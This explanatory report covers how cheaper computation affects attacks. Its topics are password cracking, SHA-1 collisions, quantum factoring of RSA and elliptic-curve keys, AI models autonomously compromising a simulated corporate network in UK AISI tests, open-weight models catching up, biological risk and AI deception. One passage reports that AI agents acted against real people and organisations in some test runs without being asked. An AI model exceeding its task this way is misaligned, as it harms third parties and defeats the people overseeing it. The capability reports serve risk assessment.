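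Adding one bit to a random secret doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI found for AI chips, adding one bit every 1.7 years keeps the attacker's cost constant. A random character adds 6.6 bits, enough for about eleven years. Password guessing gains nothing from the matrix units in AI chips, so its cost probably falls more slowly.

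People can't memorise a longer password every few years, so websites do better to make each guess take more computation. Raising bcrypt's work factor by one doubles the computation per guess. Two of the systems that Hive Systems checked use a work factor of 12 by default, which would raise the $113 million in the table to about $450 million. Switching from NTLM to bcrypt at work factor 10 protects a password as much as adding about 25 bits to it, enough to offset about 43 years of progress in chips.

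However, the website has to do the same slow calculation at every login, usually on an ordinary processor, while the attacker can use graphics cards that do it much more cheaply. Memory-hard functions reduce that advantage by making each guess fill a large block of memory and repeatedly read parts of it back. If a guess needs 64 megabytes, a card with 32 gigabytes can work on only about 500 guesses at a time, although it has more than 20,000 arithmetic units. A specially designed chip doesn't help much either, because it needs just as much memory per guess.

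The best-known memory-hard function is Argon2, which won a public competition in 2015, according to CyberInsider's *argon2 algorithm dramatically slows password cracking by high end gpus*. When Specops tested the Argon2id version, eight RTX 5090s made 490 guesses a second, while a single server processor costing about $2,100 made 730, according to MyChesCo's *Specops Finds Low-Cost CPU Outruns GPU Rig on Argon2*. Trying all 95⁸ passwords in five years would take 58,000 of those processors, which would cost $120 million to buy. That is close to the bcrypt figure, but the attacker now has no cheaper option than the kind of processor the website itself uses. The website can also raise the attacker's cost by requiring more memory per guess.

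Encryption keys are much harder to guess than passwords because computers generate them at random and can easily use long ones. A 128-bit key has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Even at the speed of NTLM guesses, trying them all would cost about $1.5 × 10²³. The price would have to halve 50 times before a modest organisation could pay it, which would take 86 years if it halved every 1.7 years. Conventional chips will probably reach their physical limits long before then, since Ho and colleagues' estimates allow a total price fall of only about 2,300-fold, or eleven halvings.

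### How SHA-1 became affordable to break

A long key or hash doesn't protect against someone who finds a faster method than trying every possibility. SHA-1, a hash function with a 160-bit output, was once used to secure website certificates and software signatures. Its security depended on nobody finding a collision, two different files with the same hash. Anyone who could produce collisions might get an authority to sign a harmless file and then attach the signature to a harmful one.

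For a hash of *n* bits, a brute-force search for a collision takes about 2^(*n*/2) attempts, because each new hash can match any of the earlier ones. For SHA-1 that is 2⁸⁰. *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (2024) recounts that cryptographers found a method in 2005 that needed at most 2⁶⁹ attempts. Marc Stevens and colleagues in Amsterdam and at Google produced the first actual collision in 2017 with about 2⁶³.

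The price of a collision fell faster than expected. *Autonomous collision attack on OCSP services* (2016) cites a 2012 forecast by the security expert Bruce Schneier of $700,000 for 2015 and $173,000 for 2018, and a newer estimate by Stevens and two colleagues of only $75,000–120,000 in cloud rental. In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin reduced the work to about 2⁶¹ and put the cost at $11,000 on cheap rented graphics cards, or $45,000 for the more dangerous kind of collision, in which the attacker chooses how each file begins. They carried out one of the more dangerous kind in two months on 900 gaming cards. It cost them $75,000, more than their estimate, partly because rents were higher at the time.

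An individual could thus almost afford a plain collision, and a small group could easily afford the dangerous kind. Most of the drop in cost came from better mathematics, which cut the work from 2⁸⁰ to 2⁶¹ computations, a factor of about 500,000. Hardware that doubles its price-performance every 2.5 years improves only 64-fold between 2005 and 2020. But without cheap rented cards, the remaining 2⁶¹ computations would still have been too expensive for two academics.

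Browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in 2017, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants SHA-1 out of use by the end of 2030. Researchers have found collisions in its successor, SHA-256, only in versions cut to 31 of the 64 steps. A brute-force search for a collision in the full version would take 2¹²⁸ attempts.

### What Shor's algorithm breaks

Quantum computers threaten a different kind of cryptography, called public-key cryptography. It lets two computers with no prior contact set up an encrypted connection or check each other's signatures. An RSA public key contains a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor *N* can work out the private key.

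Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, factors *N* by finding a repeating pattern. Take *N* = 15 and the powers of 7, keeping only the remainder after division by 15:

1. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then the sequence starts again, so its period is 4.
2. Half the period gives 7², which leaves the remainder 4.
3. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

Those two neighbours usually share factors with *N*, which a conventional computer can extract easily. If they don't, one tries another starting number. For a 2,048-bit *N*, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can calculate the remainders for a huge number of powers in superposition and make the amplitudes interfere so that a measurement gives information about the period. A variant of this method solves the discrete-logarithm problem, on which elliptic-curve cryptography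 depends.

Longer RSA keys are a poor defence against quantum computers. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key takes 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, which are three-qubit operations that are hard to protect from errors. Doubling the key length raises that only about sixfold, to 40 billion, and at least doubles the work for honest users. Elliptic-curve keys are more exposed because they are much shorter, typically 256 bits, which was their main attraction.

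Grover's algorithm, a search method with a quadratic speedup, matters less. It reduces the search for a 128-bit key to about 2⁶⁴ steps. At Hoefler and colleagues' 10 microseconds per operation, those steps would take almost six million years, even if testing a key needed only one operation. Splitting the search among a million quantum computers would shorten it only a thousandfold, to about 6,000 years. A 256-bit key would make the search far longer still.

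### Fewer qubits every year

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney's 2025 paper reduced the estimate to under a million, with the same assumptions about hardware. The new method works with about 20,000 small primes one after another, so the machine never has to hold a 2,048-bit intermediate result and needs only about 1,400 logical qubits. Most of these are idle at any moment, and Gidney stores the idle ones using 430 physical qubits each instead of 1,352. However, the new method takes about five days instead of eight hours.

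Several groups published much lower estimates in 2026. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses denser error-correcting codes. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes qubits made of single atoms that lasers can move. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a superconducting qubit designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error. The main estimate for elliptic curves on more familiar hardware comes from Google's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026).

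| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | a month |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.1 days |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes |
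| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 | about 10 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | 29,588 | 1 hour |

The fall from 20 million qubits to one million came entirely from better methods. Much of the later fall comes from assuming better hardware, so it shouldn't count as the same kind of progress. Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut the number by another factor of ten under the same assumptions. Babbush and colleagues point out that *The Pinnacle Architecture* needs direct links between each qubit and ten others, and think a larger machine with four links per qubit may be easier to build. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the cat-qubit maker Alice & Bob, assume that one kind of error affects a qubit about once a century, which is far less often than anyone has measured. If it happens once an hour, their design needs about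 45,000 qubits.

The number of operations needed to factor RSA-2048 is also still falling. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, found circuits for factoring RSA-2048 that need 46% fewer Toffoli gates than the best version of Gidney's design with the same number of logical qubits. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes circuits, found with the help of a language model, that use fewer than a billion Toffoli gates.

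Babbush and colleagues kept their elliptic-curve circuits secret so that attackers couldn't use them, and published only a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. The secrecy may not have gained much time. Their circuits use 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates, but *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, published in November 2026, already cites an outside estimate of 25 to 28 million.

### Existing machines and the deadlines

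No existing quantum computer is close to running such an attack. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the largest at 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and demonstrations of logical qubits at a few dozen to about a hundred. Physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array but have not computed with them. IBM's Starling, planned for 2029, would be able to perform enough operations for Babbush and colleagues' attack but would have only a sixth of the 1,200 logical qubits the attack needs.

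Starling would come close to breaking a 512-bit version of the older Diffie–Hellman system, a smaller target that Pappalardo and colleagues propose as a milestone. Breaking it takes 208 logical qubits and about 5 million Toffoli gates per run. Conventional computers can already break keys of that size, so success would be more a warning than a new threat.

Defenders can switch to encryption based on problems that no known quantum algorithm solves quickly. According to Hive Systems, NIST finalised its first standards for such encryption in August 2024, and a 2026 executive order gives US federal agencies until about 2030–2031 to migrate. A NIST draft that Gidney cites would deprecate the vulnerable systems after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Gidney doesn't necessarily expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he supports those dates because he wants "security to not be contingent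 on progress being slow". Even 2030 may be too late for data that must stay secret for a long time, since an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once such a computer exists.

### Could small actors be early users?

Small actors are unlikely to own one of the first machines that can break these keys. The resource estimates are in qubits and hours, not dollars, but a machine hundreds of times larger than today's will surely cost more than a modest organisation can spend. Renting is more plausible, because quantum computing companies already sell access through the cloud, and an attack on an elliptic-curve key might take less than half an hour. But the owner would probably notice, because very few machines would be large enough and the customer would have to submit an enormous circuit that used most of the hardware.

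The possible reward is large enough that some people will try anyway. Babbush and colleagues count over 1.7 million bitcoins held at an old type of address that leaves the public key exposed. Many of the owners have lost their private keys or abandoned the coins, so nobody will move them to safer addresses. Even a slow quantum computer could attack these, since the public key stays exposed for years. Stealing from an ordinary bitcoin payment is harder, because the attacker has to find the private key before the network records the payment, which takes about ten minutes on average. Babbush and colleagues think a fast superconducting machine could find it in about nine minutes if it completed half the calculation in advance.

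Small actors could also benefit from a quantum computer run by someone else. Some cryptocurrency systems rely on fixed public parameters, and a quantum computer would need to recover the secret behind them only once to create a permanent back door. Anyone who bought or stole that secret could then carry out the attack on an ordinary computer. Some privacy services and parts of Ethereum have this weakness, but Bitcoin does not.

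## Attacks carried out with AI models

Guessing passwords takes hardware and patience but little skill. Most other attacks have needed trained people, whom few criminals can hire. AI models can now do some of that skilled work, so attackers can pay for computation instead of hiring people to do it.

### The widening-actors argument

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors predicted that AI would make attacks cheaper by replacing human labour and expertise. More people could then carry out a given attack, and each could attack more often and choose from more targets.

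The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this reasoning further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines a world in which anyone can build a nuclear weapon from common materials. Almost nobody would want to destroy a city, but a few people among billions would, and no police force could watch everyone. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments get much better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. Bostrom leaves open whether this is true, and claims only that nobody should be confident it is false.

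The expected number of attackers is the number of people able to attack times the share of them who are willing. Suppose one person in ten million would carry out a certain attack if they could. A group of 1,000 capable specialists has about a one in 10,000 chance of including such a person, while a group of 100 million capable people would include about ten. Widening access therefore matters most for attacks in which a single success does enormous harm.

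In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful offensive capabilities out of the wrong hands.

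The argument holds only if the capability gets cheaper, a lack of computation is what holds attackers back, and defenders gain less than attackers from the same progress. The access effect makes the first condition likely in every field. Whether the other two hold depends on the kind of attack.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The best public measurements for hacking come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 runs. A newer version of the model finished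 6 of 10 in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens. Breunig (2026) put the cost at $12,500 per attempt in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. That figure is an upper limit because, as Crosley (2026) points out in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, it prices every token at Mythos Preview's output rate of $125 per million, while input tokens cost $25 per million.

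In July, AISI published prices for other models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The table combines these prices with AISI's earlier results and those from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Model | Parameters | Runs finished | Average steps | Cost per run |
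|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | closed | 3 of 10 | 22 | not published |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May) | closed | 6 of 10 | not given | not published |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | closed | 3 of 10 | not given | not published |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | none | 16 | $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | none | 11 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | open | none | not given | $1.19 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 1 of 10 | 17 | not published |

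The $85 for Opus 4.6 works out to 85 cents per million tokens, much less than its list price of $5 per million input tokens, probably because text that an agent rereads is billed at a discount.

Nobody has published the price of a completed run. Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus 4.6, so a full run probably cost around $425, assuming the same mix of tokens. Dividing by the success rate gives about $1,400 per completed attack in April and $700 in May. The same number of tokens from Claude Mythos 5.2 would cost about $136.

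An individual with $10,000 could afford 23 runs at $425 each. Even at Breunig's figure of $12,500 per run, a small group with $1 million could pay for 80. Small actors can therefore afford the computation to attempt such an attack. Their obstacle was a lack of skill, and a capable model now supplies much of that skill for less than an expert would probably charge for 20 hours of work.

However, the simulation leaves out several things that make real attacks hard. It starts with the attacker already inside the network, has no active defenders, and doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

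AISI later tested an agent against more realistic defences by having it attack a copy of AISI's own research platform. By Crosley's account, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced one recognised some of it as abnormal. Detection also limits the value of repeated attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent runs, but a real company that notices the first attempt will change its defences before the second.

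People who use AI agents can cause attacks without intending to. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber test, although nobody had asked them to. Crosley reports that AISI found no resulting harm and had switched off the developers' filters for the test. Still, counting only people who intend to attack leaves out those who give a capable agent a difficult goal and don't supervise it.

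### How soon open models follow

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short, self-contained tasks but only a seven-month-old one on the simulated network. CAISI estimated in September that its successor, GLM-5.3, was about four months behind, while Epoch AI estimated 6 to 7 months in October, so the measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests.

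AISI estimated in February that the length of tasks frontier models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, so the difference may have been larger. AISI can't measure the difference well because both models solve nearly all of its longest tasks.

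Open models also catch up on some tasks much sooner than on others. Kimi K3 finished the simulated network once in July, three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But when UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, it never took full control of the program. The best closed models succeeded on 20 of the 41 on average.

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai trained specifically to find software flaws, came closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws in one test. It trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks. Crosley cites a comparison by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anyone could download GLM-5.3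 from the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and judged it too dangerous for general release.

The makers of downloaded models can't enforce their safeguards, because, as CAISI notes, people who host a model themselves can get around them.

### Have attacks become more common?

According to Epoch AI's review of the evidence on Mythos, sceptics often point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests, yet its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe.

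In June and September 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked US adults about cyber incidents. Epoch AI reports no detectable increase in incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June.

Such polls can rule out a large wave of attacks on ordinary people, but they would easily miss a smaller one. Epoch AI's Ipsos polls use a panel recruited from random addresses, and the one in *Polling on AI usage* (2026) had 2,015 respondents. If the cyber polls were about as large and 30% of people reported an incident, the change between two polls would have a 90% margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. A real increase of two points, or more than five million additional victims, could go unnoticed.

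The June poll also came two months after Mythos Preview and after GPT-5.5 launched, so it may already include some effect of AI. Three months is a short time for criminals to adopt new tools. Individuals often don't know that someone has stolen their data, especially if the thief took it from a company.

Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) summarises a report by the telecoms company Verizon on more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of the breaches and through stolen credentials in 13%. Flaws had overtaken credentials as the most common route. This shift is consistent with AI making flaws easier to exploit, but the ranking doesn't establish the cause. Clyde & Co think AI's most immediate effect may often be to make existing techniques faster and better.

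Other polls are less reassuring. In Ipsos' *Half of Americans report being a victim of a scam*, the share of people who said they had been victims rose by ten percentage points in a year. That poll covered a longer period and included identity theft and scams, which don't require hacking. Wording also makes a big difference. In April 2025, Pew Research Center asked about six specific kinds of online scam or attack, and 32% of US adults said at least one had happened to them in the past year.

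### Defenders with the same models

A software company can use a model to find and fix its own flaws before anyone attacks. Breunig argues that a defender has to spend more tokens looking for flaws than attackers will, and compares this to cryptocurrency's "proof of work", in which success depends on raw computation. On this view, falling prices favour neither side, because both pay less.

Defenders have some advantages that this comparison leaves out. They know their own code and systems, a single fix protects every user, and companies that rely on the same open-source software can share the cost of checking it. But attackers need to find only one flaw that the defenders missed.

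Defenders have also had a head start. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations that maintain important software. Crosley reports that, by Anthropic's own count, these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws before comparable models became public. Epoch AI (2026) found that major organisations published about 1,550 serious flaws in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. This helps defenders if the flaws have been fixed, but every user still has to install the fixes.

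Mozilla was one of the early users. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the better models and the engineers' improved methods for directing them and filtering out false alarms. Browser makers used to aim only to make attacks too expensive for anyone without an almost unlimited budget. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* now claims that defenders "have a chance to win, decisively". This is plausible for a well-staffed browser maker that can update most of its users automatically.

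Slow updates undo much of this advantage. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and working out how to exploit it used to take rare expertise. Anthropic says that expertise is largely no longer needed, since Mythos Preview built working exploits for almost half of the recent Firefox fixes it tried. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, turned fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases before users could install them, at roughly $1,000 each, which an individual could afford.

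People disagree about whether most organisations can keep up with attackers. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that systems that stop one attack can also stop millions of others. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's company depends on open models, but he has a point that defenders can also run them privately.

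For small defenders, computation isn't the main obstacle either. AISI's search for weaknesses in its own platform used less than £1,000 worth of tokens, and one model found a five-step way in for under £150. Crosley says the hard part was sorting important findings from false alarms, which took AISI's most experienced engineers. A small firm or a local water company may have nobody who can do this. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore recommends that Congress fund support for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities.

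Defenders get a shorter head start when the most capable new model is open. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and held back the parameters for only two weeks. Defenders who had already used closed models for months had more time, but two weeks isn't enough for a hospital to test and install a long list of updates.

### Biological attacks

Biological design models, which are trained on protein or DNA sequences and can generate new ones, need much less computation than the largest general models. Training AlphaFold would cost about $160 today, but some of the others are much larger. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, took about 10²⁴ FLOP. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about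 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training it would cost about $3.6 million on H100s at the March 2026 contract rate. Grok 4 took more than 200 times as much computation as Evo 2.

A modest organisation could therefore train a model like Evo 2, and others can download Evo 2 for free. But computation isn't enough without the right data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, which makes the model much less useful for designing them.

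US policy briefly took the lower computing needs into account. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A design is also only a string of letters. Someone who wants to cause harm still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to turn it into a working organism. General chatbots might help with the skill, and the research organisation Active Site tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, it gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of real laboratory tasks, randomly assigning them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone.

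Of the 77 participants with AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. A rough 95% range for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a 6-point increase would nearly double the success rate.

The AI group did better in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, Active Site estimates that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. It concludes that the models gave at most a modest benefit.

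The more important result is probably that more than 90% of both groups failed, even though participants had a proper laboratory and the necessary materials and didn't have to hide what they were doing. Much laboratory skill, such as noticing that cells look unhealthy or handling samples without contaminating them, comes from practice and is hard to convey in written instructions.

The trial supplied the materials, so it didn't test how hard they are to get, which is another obstacle an attacker would face. Many companies that make DNA to order check their customers and the requested sequences, though rules differ between countries. Cheaper computation doesn't make the materials or the practice easier to get.

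The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and later ones are much more capable. They may be better at explaining mistakes in an experiment, particularly from photographs or video. Nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so it isn't clear how much the result still applies. The trial also studied novices, and a trained biologist could benefit from AI in different ways.

The premise that defenders gain less is more convincing in biology than in software. A browser maker can send out a fix within days, while the fastest vaccine so far, against Covid-19, took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to its first authorisation. AI may speed up the design of vaccines, but testing and manufacturing them still takes time. Bostrom's argument applies best to biological attacks, since a single success could harm a very large number of people. For now, the small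 number of people with the necessary skills and materials seems to limit such attacks more than the price of computation does.

### Deception

Computation for fake voices, pictures and messages is already so cheap that further price cuts hardly matter. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary election. The man who made the recording told NBC News that it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. The Federal Communications Commission later imposed a $6 million fine on the political consultant who commissioned it.

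Video costs more, but individuals can still afford it. In late 2025, OpenAI charged 10 cents a second, or $6 a minute, for video from its Sora 2 model. Free programs that run on a gaming graphics card can swap one person's face for another's during a live call. Fraud with faked video can bring in far more than it costs. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the colleagues he saw were fake.

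At DeepSeek V4 Flash's prices, generating a million personal messages costs about $150 if the model reads 500 tokens about each recipient and writes a 300-token message. Delivering them is harder because the sender needs accounts or phone numbers, and spam filters block many of the messages.

Persuasion doesn't seem to require the largest models either. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss politics with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than the model's size or whether it tailored its arguments to the person. The most persuasive versions also made more false claims. Since fine-tuning a small model is cheap, a small group could probably produce a fairly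 persuasive one. The group would still have to get people to talk to the model, whereas the researchers could pay their participants.

Most people already receive more scam attempts than they can pay attention to. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), 92% of US adults said they encounter suspected scams at least once a month, and 17% said they had lost money to one. Sending more messages of the same quality would probably gain scammers little. AI is more likely to increase the damage by making each attempt more convincing, or by letting one scammer hold thousands of long conversations at once, which used to take many people.

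Defenders can use models to filter messages and detect fake recordings, but better fakes can make a detector out of date. Some precautions work however good the fake is. For example, a company can stop a fraud that uses a cloned voice or face by confirming every large payment with a call to a number it already has, which adds a few minutes per payment.
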